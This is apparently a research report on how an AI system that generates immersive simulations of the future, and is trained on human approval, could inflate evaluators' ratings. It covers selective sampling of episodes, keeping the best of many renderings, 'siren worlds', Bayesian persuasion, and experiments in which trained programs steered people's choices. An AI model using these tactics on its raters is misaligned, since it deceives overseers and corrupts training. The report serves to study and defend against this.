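# AI-Generated Immersive Simulations and the Manipulation of Evaluators' Judgments

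## Showing a future to someone who must judge it

People who evaluate a plan for the future usually read about it. With a generated simulation, they can instead experience a version of that future through a headset or on a screen, then rate it. This matters for AI safety because developers already train AI systems on human ratings. If the system that learns from the ratings also builds the simulation, it can score better either by offering a better future or by making the same future look more pleasing. Whether a pleasing presentation raises ratings more in a simulation than in text, and what could limit its influence, are open questions.

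The evaluator is the person whose rating trains or steers the AI system. Textual feedback is a rating the evaluator gives after reading a description of a future, and experiential feedback is a rating they give after going through a simulation of one. The generator is whatever turns a predicted future into the description or simulation.

### Training on approval

Approval training means adjusting an AI system so that its outputs receive higher ratings from evaluators, or from a model of them. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chat assistants. It runs in four steps:

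1. The system produces some outputs, say two answers to the same question.
2. An evaluator rates them, or picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a second model to the collected ratings, so that it can predict the score an evaluator would give to an output that nobody has looked at.
4. Developers adjust the system, over many rounds, towards outputs that score highly on that second model.

The second model does most of the scoring, since it can score far more outputs than people can. But it learns only from evaluators' ratings. If evaluators rated answers higher for sounding confident as well as for being correct, the second model will too, and the system will be adjusted to sound more confident. This can happen whenever some feature of the output raises the rating and the system can vary that feature, even if nobody programmed the system to please and it has no intention to deceive. In text,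 those features are mostly wording, order and omission. A simulation adds light, sound, faces, pace, and the choice of whose life to show.

### Why anyone would want experiential feedback

There is a good case for letting evaluators experience a simulated future. Take a future in which machines do most paid work and people work ten hours a week. A paragraph can state those facts, along with incomes and the share of people who are lonely, but it can hardly convey what an ordinary afternoon would be like, and most of the good or harm would lie in ordinary afternoons. People also predict their own reactions poorly. Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts, and they often find that people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will move them. An evaluator who has only read about the ten-hour week has to make such a forecast, while one who has spent an hour in a simulation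 of it can report an actual reaction, though only to a small sample of that life.

A simulation can mislead an evaluator even when nobody intends it to. A text can cover a whole population in one line, while a simulation shows episodes, such as one person's day, and an evaluator has time for only a few. People also choose differently when they learn outcomes from samples than when they read the odds, a finding called the description-experience gap. They often give rare outcomes less weight after sampling. If one resident in fifty does very badly under the ten-hour week, someone who reads the figures will know it, but someone who visits five randomly chosen residents will probably not meet anyone who does.

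### Three jobs, and the pair that causes trouble

The whole arrangement involves three jobs:

- **Forecasting:** working out what the future would be like, including how it would go for different people.
- **Presenting:** choosing which episodes the evaluator goes through and in what order, and rendering them.
- **Earning the reward:** being the system that training adjusts towards higher ratings.

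A presenter with nothing to gain from the rating may present a future badly, but there is no particular reason for its mistakes to raise the rating. If the system that presents the future is also rewarded for the rating, training favours whatever presentation raises it, and this can happen without any change in the future itself. The simplest example is selective sampling, where the system chooses episodes for their effect on the rating instead of at random.

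A system that both makes the forecast and earns the reward could predict that everything will go well. This is also a real problem, but it is older and easier to address than the problem of a system choosing which scenes to show. Other people can compare a forecast's claims with rival forecasts or, eventually, with events, but they have no claim to check when a system shows a resident's Tuesday and leaves out her Wednesday.

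Some engineers already store the facts of a generated world separately from its pictures, for reasons unrelated to ratings. *Programmable World Model* (2026) describes a framework that stores the state of the world explicitly and uses a video model mainly to draw it, because video generation alone is a poor way of keeping track of what is true in that world. In principle, an auditor could compare this record with the picture, but someone would still have to decide which part of the record to draw.

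### Three kinds of misleading simulation

A simulation is inaccurate when it shows things that the forecast does not support, such as an empty waiting room when long queues are forecast. Inaccuracy may come from technical failure, in which case it can raise or lower the rating. Checking each scene against the forecast would reveal the inaccuracy.

An accurate but selective simulation passes that check. Every resident it shows exists in the forecast and has as good a day there as the one shown, but it leaves out the residents who have bad days. The fault is in the selection, not in any single scene, so an auditor would have to know how the generator chose the scenes, or draw a new set and compare.

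Other simulations work on the evaluator's perception or emotions. The scenes may be accurate and even typical, but the evening light, the music, or a guide with a warm voice who remembers the evaluator's name raises the rating. This category has a fuzzy boundary. Every rendering has some light and some pace, and a future that really is pleasant ought to feel pleasant, so it makes no sense to demand a presentation without emotional effect.

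A more workable demand is that the presentation be neutral, meaning that its episodes, order and style follow from a rule that ignores the expected rating. For example, a presenter could draw residents by lot, show days in calendar order, and use the same lighting for every future under comparison. A neutral presentation of a bad forecast is still wrong, and a neutral rule can still be clumsy.

### What generated worlds can do in late 2026

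Interactive world models would present the future to the evaluator. These AI systems generate video frame by frame in response to the user's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie line is the best known. *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk abstract from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that the 2025 Genie model ran in real time at 720p (ordinary high-definition video) and 24 frames a second. Users could alter the world by typing, which the abstract presents as a way to model counterfactuals.

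Google DeepMind announced Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, in The Indian Express, reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, advertises near-photographic scenes with sound, characters who talk with the user and with each other, and changes to weather, cast or events on a typed request. The page also lists limitations that affect its use for visiting a future. Interaction lasts a few minutes, and details drift. The model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, which would matter to an evaluator judging a plan for her own town. Interactions among several independent characters remain a research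 problem, which would matter for simulating almost any future society.

Other developers report much longer sessions. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), published in September, describes 720p video at 24 frames a second, with audio and no preset session length. At Robbyant, the company behind the open LingBot-World models, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, ran one session for over an hour with no visible loss of quality. Their system streams 720p video at 60 frames a second. *Alaya-EVOKE* (2026) presents two hours of uninterrupted generation, and *LongForcing* (2026) up to 24 hours. *ABot-World-0* (2026) reports real-time generation on a single desktop graphics processor rather than in a data centre.

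These figures come from the developers' own demonstrations, and the longest are based on moments sampled from the run. They measure only how long the picture stays good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that when a user of their system leaves a place and later returns, the model tends to generate the place again, so that the world is "persistent in appearance but not in identity". This is a serious defect for an evaluator, because the neighbour she met in the first ten minutes may have a different house or face by the end of the hour.

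Tests across several models point the same way. In *WorldRoamBench*, Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten models on over a thousand cases, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds. They scored how well each model followed the controls, maintained picture quality, respected physics and remembered the scene, and found none that was reliable on all four. Memory declined most sharply as sessions grew longer, and some models let characters walk through solid obstacles. Several of these researchers work at Alibaba, whose own model was among those that fell short. In November, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *SceneMemBench*, including Genie 3 but not Genie 4. They found that showing the same scene from a new position was generally harder for the models than returning to a view they had already shown. They also point out that long, coherent video does not establish that a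 model remembers a scene.

An evaluator in late 2026 could spend a few vivid minutes with speaking characters, or an hour in a good-looking place that is not fully consistent. In either case, someone has to choose which part of the future the evaluator sees.

Current systems already have a component that could choose the events. In Gao and colleagues' system, a "director" model that reads images and text watches the scene and proposes what might happen next. Its proposals appear beside the picture, each assigned to a key. They are either actions for the character or changes to the surroundings, such as twilight falling. Users can add other events, but the director supplies the default options. In Runway's system, one participant can play a character while another, also called the director, reshapes the scene around the player. In one demonstration, an automated agent controls both an adventurer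 and the lighting of the castle he is in. Runway also found that quality is currently better when somebody writes the events in advance than when the user improvises them, so the best-looking sessions are also those in which an author has decided the most beforehand.

A world model predicts the next frame from the previous frames and the user's input. It does not forecast what a ten-hour week would do to marriages or rents. A forecast of that kind would have to come from elsewhere and enter the world model as a prompt, and the model fills in any details the prompt leaves out. Runway notes that when a live user turns around, the model has to invent most of what comes into view. A viewer has no obvious way to tell the invented details from those in the forecast. Google DeepMind puts an invisible watermark on everything Genie 4 produces, but this only identifies the scene as generated, which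 an evaluator would already know.

No laboratory is publicly known to train an AI system on people's ratings of immersive futures. Gao and colleagues describe their training from video collection to the last stage, in which a fast model learns to imitate a slower one, and no stage uses human ratings. Runway's shorter account covers fine-tuning on scripted scenes and then conversion to real-time use, and it doesn't mention ratings either. Google DeepMind's product page gives no training recipe for Genie 4. Private work could exist. Approval training for text, world models that can render a scene to order, and directors that decide what happens in it are all public, and the remaining step would be to train a director on people's ratings.

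### Two measures

High ratings alone don't show that something has gone wrong, because the future might be good. A better test holds the future fixed and varies only the presentation. Some evaluators see the future as the system chose to present it, and comparable evaluators see the same future presented neutrally. The presentation gain is the first group's rating minus the second group's. Since both groups rate the same future, the gain can't come from a difference in how good the future is.

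The same procedure works for text, by comparing a description the system wrote to score well with one composed by a neutral rule. The format difference is the presentation gain in an immersive simulation minus the presentation gain in text, for the same futures. A positive value would mean that experiential feedback is more open to this kind of manipulation than textual feedback. "Presentation gain" and "format difference" are terms coined for this report.

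Simply comparing evaluators' ratings after they visit a future with their ratings after they read about it would not show whether the simulation manipulated them. Higher ratings after a visit may only mean that the text left out something good, and conveying what text leaves out is the reason for building simulations. The format difference avoids this problem by comparing each format with its own neutral version. It could also be negative, because a writer can easily leave out an unpleasant fact, while a visitor who is free to explore may discover it.

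## What theory predicts when one system builds the simulation and is rewarded for approval

The presentation gain and the format difference both rest on the assumption that one part of a rating comes from the future being shown and another part from how it is shown. A small model makes that assumption explicit and gives a rough idea of how large the second part could become, although only experiments can measure its actual size.

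### A rating in three parts

Let f be a future, p a presentation of it, and m the format, either text or simulation. The model treats the evaluator's rating as a sum:

rating = V(f) + B(f, p, m) + noise

V(f) is the value of the future on the rating scale. B(f, p, m) is the presentation effect, which is how much this way of showing the future raises or lowers the rating, including by leaving things out. The noise averages zero and covers the evaluator's mood, her general leniency, and, when episodes are drawn at random, chance differences in which ones she sees.

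Approval training adjusts a system to raise the expected rating. The noise averages to zero, so the expected rating is V plus B. Improving the future by one point, which raises V, therefore increases the expected rating as much as making it look one point better, which raises B. The system will tend to learn whichever kind of change is easier to find. If the system only presents someone else's forecast, V is fixed and any increase in the expected rating during training comes from B.

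Now let p* be the presentation that the trained system chooses and p0 the neutral one. With E for the expected value, the two measures are:

presentation gain: G(f, m) = E[rating with p*] − E[rating with p0] = B(f, p*, m) − B(f, p0, m)

format difference: D(f) = G(f, simulation) − G(f, text)

V cancels in the first line, so calculating the gain doesn't require knowing how good the future really is. The neutral presentation may also affect evaluators' judgments, since a dull presentation rule can make a good future look dull. The gain counts only what the system's choices add to that effect.

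The model and the arithmetic below leave out cases where a visit changes what the evaluator cares about. In those cases, there is no fixed V to compare her rating with, and somebody has to decide whether the visit taught her something or manipulated her.

### Random days and chosen days

Suppose that 95% of days in future X are worth +1 to the people living through them, and the other 5% are worth −10. The average day in X is worth 0.45. In future Y every day is worth 0.8, so Y is better. An evaluator who already knows Y visits some days of X, averages their values, and prefers X if the average is above 0.8.

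With ten days drawn by lot, a single bad day pulls her average down to −0.1, so she goes wrong only if she meets no bad day at all. The chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. More days help a great deal, provided that they come at random:

| Days of X visited | Wrongly prefers X, random days | Wrongly prefers X, days chosen to please |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 100% |
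| 50 | 8% | 100% |
| 100 | 4% | 100% |
| 200 | 1% | 100% |

(The decline is bumpier than the table suggests. Going from 55 random days to 56 raises the error from 6% to 22%, because a single bad day is then no longer enough to pull the average down to 0.8. The trend is still downward.)

In the last column, the system shows only good days, so her average is exactly 1 however long she stays. Because 95 of every 100 days are good, the system can easily find enough of them. It needs about 53 candidate days, on average, to find 50 good ones. A longer visit may even make her more confident in the wrong answer.

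In the model, the error from chosen days is part of B, so averaging over more episodes does not remove it. Random sampling is attractive as a remedy because it replaces this error with noise, which does average out, though ten random days would still mislead most evaluators.

This example gives little reason to think that selection misleads evaluators more in a simulation than in text. An honest text can state that one day in twenty is terrible, and a text that omits this misleads as much as a simulation that shows only good days. If the reader doesn't notice the omission, the expected rating rises from 0.45 to 1 in both formats, so the format difference is zero. Measured by choices instead of ratings, the difference is negative. Selection raises the share of evaluators who wrongly prefer X from 0% to 100% in text, but only from 60% to 100% in a ten-day simulation, because even an honest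 simulation misleads many of them.

### The best of many renderings

A system can also leave the days alone and vary how they look and sound. Suppose it renders the same day n times, with different light, music and pacing. The presentation effects of these renderings scatter around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation s, which will be called the spread. The system keeps the rendering with the largest effect. A neutral rule would pick one without regard to its effect and get zero on average, so the expected presentation gain is

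G = s × e(n)

where e(n) is the average height of the best of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

The difference between formats then depends on the spread in each format and how many versions the system tries in each. The next table uses invented spreads, in points on a ten-point scale, only to show how these two factors interact.

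| Spread in text | Spread in simulation | Texts tried | Simulations tried | Gain in text | Gain in simulation | Format difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 | +1.54 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 2.51 | 3.08 | +0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 3.24 | 3.08 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 2.51 | 1.54 | −0.97 |

So it isn't enough to show that simulations move people more than texts do. A system that can try a thousand texts for every ten simulations could still gain more from text, even if each simulation has twice the effect. But the gain grows slowly with the number of attempts. The system has to try between 500 and 600 texts to match ten simulations whose effects have twice the spread.

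The system has to predict which rendering will please the evaluator, and the worse its predictions, the less it gains from choosing among several. If its predictions correlate with the true effects at 0.7, the gain from choosing among ten renderings falls from 1.54 standard deviations to about 1.08. Approval is probably easier to predict for text at present, because developers have collected ratings of text for years, while nobody is publicly known to have trained a system on ratings of immersive futures.

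The other complication is that a system can learn during training which features work and use them all together, rather than just trying things blindly and keeping the best. Take a presentation with 25 independent features, each of which can add or subtract 0.2 points. Random settings of these features have a spread of one point, and the best of 100 random settings gains about 2.5 points. A system that has learned the good setting of every feature gains 5. Having four times as many features of the same strength would double the spread but quadruple the maximum gain. If simulations have many more adjustable features than texts, the table understates what a well-trained system could do with them.

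### Siren worlds

So far the future has been fixed. A system that also chooses which future to propose can raise its rating through the future's value (V) or the presentation's effect (B), and the same arithmetic gives the split. Suppose it considers 100 pairs, each a future with a presentation, and keeps the pair with the highest expected rating. If V and B vary independently with a spread of one point each, the chosen pair is rated about 3.5 points above average, and half of that comes from V. With neutral presentations, the same search would have found a future 2.5 points better than average. If the spread of B is two points, the chosen pair is rated 5.6 points above average, but its future is only 1.1 points better than average.

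In this version, chasing approval wastes most of the effort but still improves the future a little. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) argued that the outcome could be far worse. His thought experiment begins with a hostile superintelligent AI whose operators allow it only to design future worlds and present them for human inspection, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve of a world, its plan goes ahead. The AI carries out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

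Armstrong argued that such an AI would design a "siren world", which looks irresistibly attractive but hides something hideous. People examine a world using what he called inspection criteria, which include their values and the ways they would explore the world, follow up first impressions and try to find out what is really going on. However cunning these criteria are, they are much simpler than a whole future, so they can miss a great deal of suffering.

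Armstrong imagined how he might fall for one himself. At first the world looks complicated and somewhat frightening, with a hint of something more behind it. As he explores, he seems to find in it what he had always valued but could not put into words, and further exploration resolves any doubt he has. This resembles a long visit much more than reading a report, although Armstrong does not compare the two formats.

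He then removed the hostile AI from the scenario. If siren worlds are possible at all, an unrestricted search for whatever scores highest on inspection could find one that nobody had designed. It could also find what he called "marketing worlds", which have no hidden evil but are optimised entirely to make a good impression. Really good worlds would be unlikely to score highest, since they are "optimised for being good rather than seeming good". Extra checks before the inspection would not solve the problem, because the search would then favour worlds that pass the checks as well.

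He proposed searching less hard. People could pick at random among the worlds that seem good enough, or stop at the first one. They could rank only a thousand random worlds, though he thought they would have to search at least a trillion to find good ones. Or they could compare only the futures that follow from, say, 25 actual yes-or-no decisions. Those decisions produce about 33 million futures, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, unless one of the decisions switches on an AI that optimises the world to look good on inspection.

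Among the objections to the post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, one reader asked how anybody would search through possible universes when nobody has the computing power to simulate them. The answer in the thread was that people might simply ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its own choice, glance at the result, and approve or reject it. That requires no such search, and it is very nearly the arrangement this section considers.

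The same reader also suggested that the problem was overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training data. The reply was that the AI would be fitting the wrong target: people's approval of its choice rather than whether the choice was good. More data fixes ordinary overfitting, but more ratings of the same kind would only teach a system more about what evaluators approve of.

A longer exchange concerned whether a world that excels on the qualities people inspect is likely to be good in other respects too. The objector argued that such a world is unlikely to be terrible on the rest, since a free, educated and fair society will probably also have little crime, just as a car designed for speed and efficiency will end up streamlined. The reply was that an AI with enough control over how the inhabitants look and behave could produce the appearance of liberty without the liberty.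 The objection has some force for futures that people would have to build and maintain, but much less for simulations, because an AI can depict a free society just as easily when the future it forecasts is bad.

Other commenters doubted that the best-looking world would be worse than a random one, since looking good is some evidence of being good. The calculation with 100 pairs supports them, but only because it treats value and presentation effect as independent. If effort spent on appearances makes people's lives worse, the two are negatively correlated. If presentation effect also has twice the spread of value, any correlation below −0.5 makes the winning future worse than average. Nobody knows the correlation for real plans, so I would treat this outcome as possible but not as the default.

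One comment describes a case where random sampling fails. Suppose the inspection shows a random spot on the Earth's surface, and one possible future contains an AI that has covered the Earth in billboards carrying a persuasive argument for building that AI. Every random view then contains the argument. Random sampling stops the presenter from choosing the episodes, but it doesn't protect against a future in which every part is designed for the visitor.

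The presentation gain would also miss a siren world, which looks wonderful even under a neutral presentation and so would have a gain close to zero. A low gain suggests that the presenter did little to inflate approval, but it isn't evidence that the future is good.

### What a sceptical evaluator can discount

The evaluator in these examples takes what she sees at face value. A more suspicious one would ask why she is seeing these days and not others. Economists have worked out how much that suspicion can protect an evaluator, using models in which one party holds the evidence and the other decides.

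Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she assumes it is very unfavourable. A salesman whose data are slightly better than her worst assumption then does better by showing them. This makes silence look even worse for the next salesman, and so on up the scale, so the only stable outcome is full disclosure.

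An evaluator cannot go through every day of a simulated future, however, so her situation is closer to a second version of the model, in which the buyer can take in only k of the N items. In the equilibrium Milgrom describes, the salesman shows the k most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each missing item is no better than the worst one shown. This keeps her from being fooled, but it requires her to know N. Milgrom mentioned the case in which the buyer cannot verify N but did not explore it.

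A variation on future X shows how much depends on that number. An evaluator thinks it equally likely that X has the 5% of terrible days or has none at all. She visits 50 days and all of them are good. If the system drew only those days, she should put the chance of the bad version at about 7%. An average day of X is then worth 0.96 to her, and she should choose X over Y. If the system instead drew 55 days and dropped up to five, it could show her 50 good days 94% of the time even under the bad version. Her visit is then almost no evidence against the bad version, whose chance is still about 49%. An average day is worth 0.73, and she should choose Y. The right choice therefore depends on whether the system drew extra days, which she can't tell from the 50 good ones.

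Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, asked whether selection always hurts an evaluator who knows about it. They compared an evaluator who sees n random observations with one who sees the n highest of k draws and knows k (Milgrom's N). Each observation is the true quality plus random variation, and the evaluator must weigh accepting something bad against rejecting something good.

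Selection can help the evaluator. With bell-shaped variation, the highest observations are also bunched more closely together, so once she has corrected for the upward shift, she can infer quality from them more precisely. She can even approach full information as the number of draws grows without limit. With exponential variation, where extreme highs are more common, selection harms her by making the evidence less precise. Selection makes no difference with the Gumbel distribution, which lies exactly on the border between helping and harming her.

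This result offers little reassurance because it assumes that a higher observation is always evidence of higher quality. That holds if better futures are better all round, including on their best days, but X has better good days than Y and a worse average. A presenter that shows only X's best days hides the days on which X is worse. The type of selection also matters. Di Tillio and colleagues found that truncation, another way of selecting evidence, harms the evaluator even when the variation is bell-shaped, a case in which picking the highest observation helps her.

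The evaluator also has to know how many draws there were. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found that uncertainty about this number tends to harm her, though a selected sample can still be better for her than a random one unless she leans strongly towards accepting. They also found that selection can help an evaluator who doesn't know it is happening. If she starts out strongly inclined to reject, flattering evidence makes her accept more proposals, both good and bad, and the gain from the good ones can outweigh the loss from the bad ones. But this effect is a poor basis for a safeguard, since it works only by cancelling one bias with another.

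In theory, discounting works for style too. If an evaluator knows that the system keeps the best of ten renderings and that the spread in ratings is two points, she can subtract 3.1 points from her rating. If the system actually tried a thousand, her corrected rating is still 3.4 points too high. An error that is the same for every future she compares doesn't change their ranking, but it can distort the ranking if some futures are easier to make appealing than others. All this assumes that she can subtract the effect of a warm voice once she knows about it, which is a question for psychology.

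Knowing how evidence was produced doesn't fully protect an evaluator from manipulation. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result, but he decides in advance what the investigation will examine. His best design gives a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A defendant with that result is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

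In the simulation version of this example, proposed futures replace the defendants, and a rule for arranging tours replaces the investigation. If 30% of the futures are good, the evaluator approves 60% of them, and half of those she approves are bad. She makes the right decision 70% of the time, the same as if she had rejected every future without taking a tour.

This result depends on how the evaluator gives her judgment. A rational evaluator's beliefs, averaged over everything the tour might show her, must equal the beliefs she started with. If her rating rises in proportion to her belief that the future is good, no choice of tours can raise her average rating across many futures. The prosecutor succeeds because the verdict changes once belief in guilt passes a threshold. Approve-or-reject judgments also have a threshold, as does picking the better of two outputs in approval training. On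 this theory, asking for graded ratings would remove one way for a presenter to manipulate the evaluator, but not the ways that rely on her mistakes.

The theory excludes those mistakes by design. Kamenica (2019), reviewing this line of research, limits it to decision makers who understand how the information arises and respond to it rationally. An economist who applied the model to persuasive AI in a LessWrong post, *Bayesian persuasion*, doubted that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most cases. Without such a list, a rational evaluator has nothing to update. An evaluator of a simulated society would lack that list. She would also face a trained system whose selection rule lies in millions of learned parameters, and even its developers might be unable to state that rule.

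### Does the format matter?

The argument that simulation is more exposed starts from its larger number of adjustable features, which a well-trained system can learn to use together.

A simulation is also harder to check than a text. A reader can go back a page, compare two figures, or notice that the section on housing gives no rents, whereas a visitor moves at the pace of the scene while a character talks to her. She also gets through fewer episodes in an hour, so she sees less of the future and has less evidence with which to catch a biased selection. If a text says that 95% of days are good, someone can compare that number with the forecast. A scene of a pleasant afternoon gives no figure for how common such afternoons are, so it can mislead her without containing anything false.

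On the other hand, text makes it easy to leave things out. A description of a town need not mention its hospital, but a visitor who walks down the main street may see the queue outside. If she chooses where to go, she selects part of the sample herself, and the presenter no longer controls all of it. This advantage exists if a stored forecast determines what is around the corner. But if the system generates the next street as she turns, exploring gives it another chance to please her.

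Text also takes little compute to produce, so a system can try many more versions of it, and the system can better predict what readers like. This may well make text the more manipulable format today. I expect this advantage to shrink as rendering takes less compute and ratings of simulations accumulate. Extra search also adds little after the first hundred or so attempts, whereas a larger spread in approval between versions multiplies the gain at every level of search.

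These predictions depend on simulations having the larger spread in ratings, which can't be determined from theory. Researchers could estimate the spread without training a system. They would produce many random presentations of the same future in each format, have comparable evaluators rate them, and compare how much the presentations' average ratings vary within each format.

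## Experiments on choosing, ordering and pacing what people experience

Experiments can test how far a presenter can sway real people by controlling what they experience, and the cleanest ones use a very simple task. A person repeatedly chooses between two options while a computer program controls when each option gives a reward. Both options give the same total number of rewards, so any lasting preference the program produces for one of them comes from timing alone.

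### A program trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used machine learning to build such a program. Participants chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiley face meant that the choice had earned a cent, and a sad face meant that it had not. Before each choice, the program set whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay, and it could not change this afterwards. It also had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. Within those rules, it was designed to get people to pick one square, called the target, as often as possible.

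Training an adversary like this takes far more rounds than volunteers could play, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained theirs against a simulated player. They built the simulated player by fitting a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had already played the game, so that it could predict a player's likely next choice from their history. The adversary, a second neural network, then played against the simulated player and received a point whenever the simulated player picked the target.

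In the final test, 157 new participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, faced the trained adversary. They chose the target 70% of the time, although the totals gave them no reason to prefer it. The stand-in had chosen it 76.4% of the time.

As in approval training, a model of people's responses did the scoring. Ordinary records of the 484 people's choices were enough to build this model, so nobody had to try manipulating them to learn how to steer the 157.

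The adversary's main difficulty was assigning all 25 rewards to the other square, since a player who found them might come to like it. In simulated games against the stand-in, the adversary waited until the player was very likely to pick the target, then assigned a reward to the other square. The reward counted towards the 25, but a player who picked the target missed it. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the rewards.

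An invented example illustrates how well this can work. Suppose that a player is 90% likely to pick the target on 50 of her choices and equally likely to pick either square on the other 50. She will pick the non-target square about 30 times. If the adversary places all 25 of that square's rewards among the 50 choices where she will probably pick the target, she will find two or three of them. The square will seem to contain a reward about 8% of the time, when the actual rate is 25%.

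In one simulated game, the adversary also began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target, then gave them less often to save some for later, and briefly increased them again whenever the player strayed from the target. Another simulated player tended to try the non-target square, get nothing, and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the non-target square just after that player had left it.

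These results depended on having the right model of the player. The adversary built for humans steered only 55.2% of choices to the target when the researchers tested it against Q-learning, a standard computer model of learning from rewards.

In another experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues let the adversary control only the order of events and gave it no information about how participants were responding. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. They made 9.5 errors on average when the rare symbols were spread at random. A different group made 11.7, about a quarter more, when the adversary arranged the same number of rare symbols and put more of them late in the session.

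They also ran an investment game in which the adversary decided how much of a participant's money to return in each of ten rounds. When trained to earn as much as possible, the adversary returned a lot at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. When trained to split earnings evenly, it produced a smaller gap between its earnings and the participant's. A developer could therefore use the same training method to counteract people's mistakes as well as to exploit them.

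### Fixed and adaptive schedules

A generated world can react to the visitor or run the same way for everyone. The Choice Engineering Competition offers a comparison relevant to how much of the steering depends on that reaction. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to submit ways of allocating rewards in the same two-option game, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. Entrants could submit either a fixed schedule, identical for every participant, or an adaptive program that set each reward based on the participant's earlier choices.

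Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tested the idea on a simulated Q-learner. A rule of thumb that put all the target's rewards first and all other rewards last led the learner to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for that learner raised this to 64%, and an adaptive one raised it to 70%.

The organisers then paired each of 3,521 people with one of the entries. The best was an adaptive algorithm by Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Participants paired with it chose the target 69.8% of the time. The effect was large by the usual standards of psychology, with a Cohen's d (the shift in standard deviations) of 1.16.

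They had entered two slightly different versions of the algorithm. One beat the best fixed schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points and the other by 2 to 7 (95% confidence intervals), so that schedule must have reached roughly 65%.

| Who was choosing | How the rewards were set | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated learner | Fixed, by rule of thumb | 55% |
| Simulated learner | Fixed, optimised for this learner | 64% |
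| Simulated learner | Adaptive, optimised for this learner | 70% |
| Simulated learner | Adaptive, optimised for a different learner | 52% |
| People | Best fixed schedule in the competition | about 65% |
| People | Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' adaptive algorithm | 69.8% |
| People | Dezfouli and colleagues' adaptive adversary | 70% |

Adaptive schedules shifted choices further from an even split, but the best fixed schedule achieved about three quarters of that shift. Preventing a generator from reacting to the visitor would probably leave much of its influence in place, if someone had optimised the fixed version too. The adaptive programs had data only on which options a person had picked, whereas a headset could also record gaze or pulse.

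The competition produced two papers. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, the organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), concluded that the most successful approach was to design rewards with a mathematical model of choice. The other paper is by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, who beat every other entry without such a model, working from the idea that people like regular patterns. The two papers' claims are compatible if the organisers' conclusion concerns the fixed schedules, which they had covered in an earlier preprint.

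Shani-Narkiss and colleagues used a few hand-written rules, based on a simple psychological idea, to match the performance of a trained adversary. Developers of simulations have few ratings to learn from, but if hand-written rules can work as well as training, that shortage may not protect evaluators for long.

### How the neglected option gets worse

Their algorithm first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth as the session went on, and shortened the interval again towards the end. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she had committed to the target again. The algorithm mostly placed the other option's rewards where she was expecting one on the target, so she was unlikely to find them. It placed any remaining rewards in the last few trials.

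This produced a feedback loop. The less often someone tried the neglected option, the easier it was to hide rewards there, and the more often she found nothing when she did try it. Each empty visit was real evidence, so it was reasonable for her to go back less often. Her low opinion of the option was false, but it was consistent with nearly everything she had seen.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think the regularity itself attracted people, though they accept that their experiment can't separate a liking for patterns from a sense of control or a dislike of uncertainty. It also can't fully separate these from the effect of hiding rewards, because the algorithm used regular patterns and hidden rewards together. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary reached the same 70% with no built-in preference for patterns, so hiding the rewards may explain much of the effect.

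Participants earned fewer rewards because of their preference. Those who faced the winning algorithm collected about 25 of the 50 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by choosing at random. Within that group, people who divided their choices fairly evenly (40% to 60% on the target) averaged 28 rewards, and the rest averaged 24.6. Some of the difference came at the end, when the leftover rewards appeared on the neglected side and only people who were still exploring found them.

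This weakens the argument that freedom to explore protects a visitor. Participants in these experiments were free to look at either option on each of 100 occasions, yet most still ended up with a lopsided impression of the options. The program only needed to influence what was there when they looked and when they didn't. A world model can do the same when it generates the scenery on the fly.

The 70% cannot be assumed to hold for judgments of whole societies, because each reward was worth a cent and the squares meant nothing to the participants. An evaluator of a future brings values, knowledge and suspicions to the judgment, and may think harder about it. Attempts to influence people outside the laboratory have mostly had much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) in which the average effect was d = 0.04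 after correcting for publication bias.

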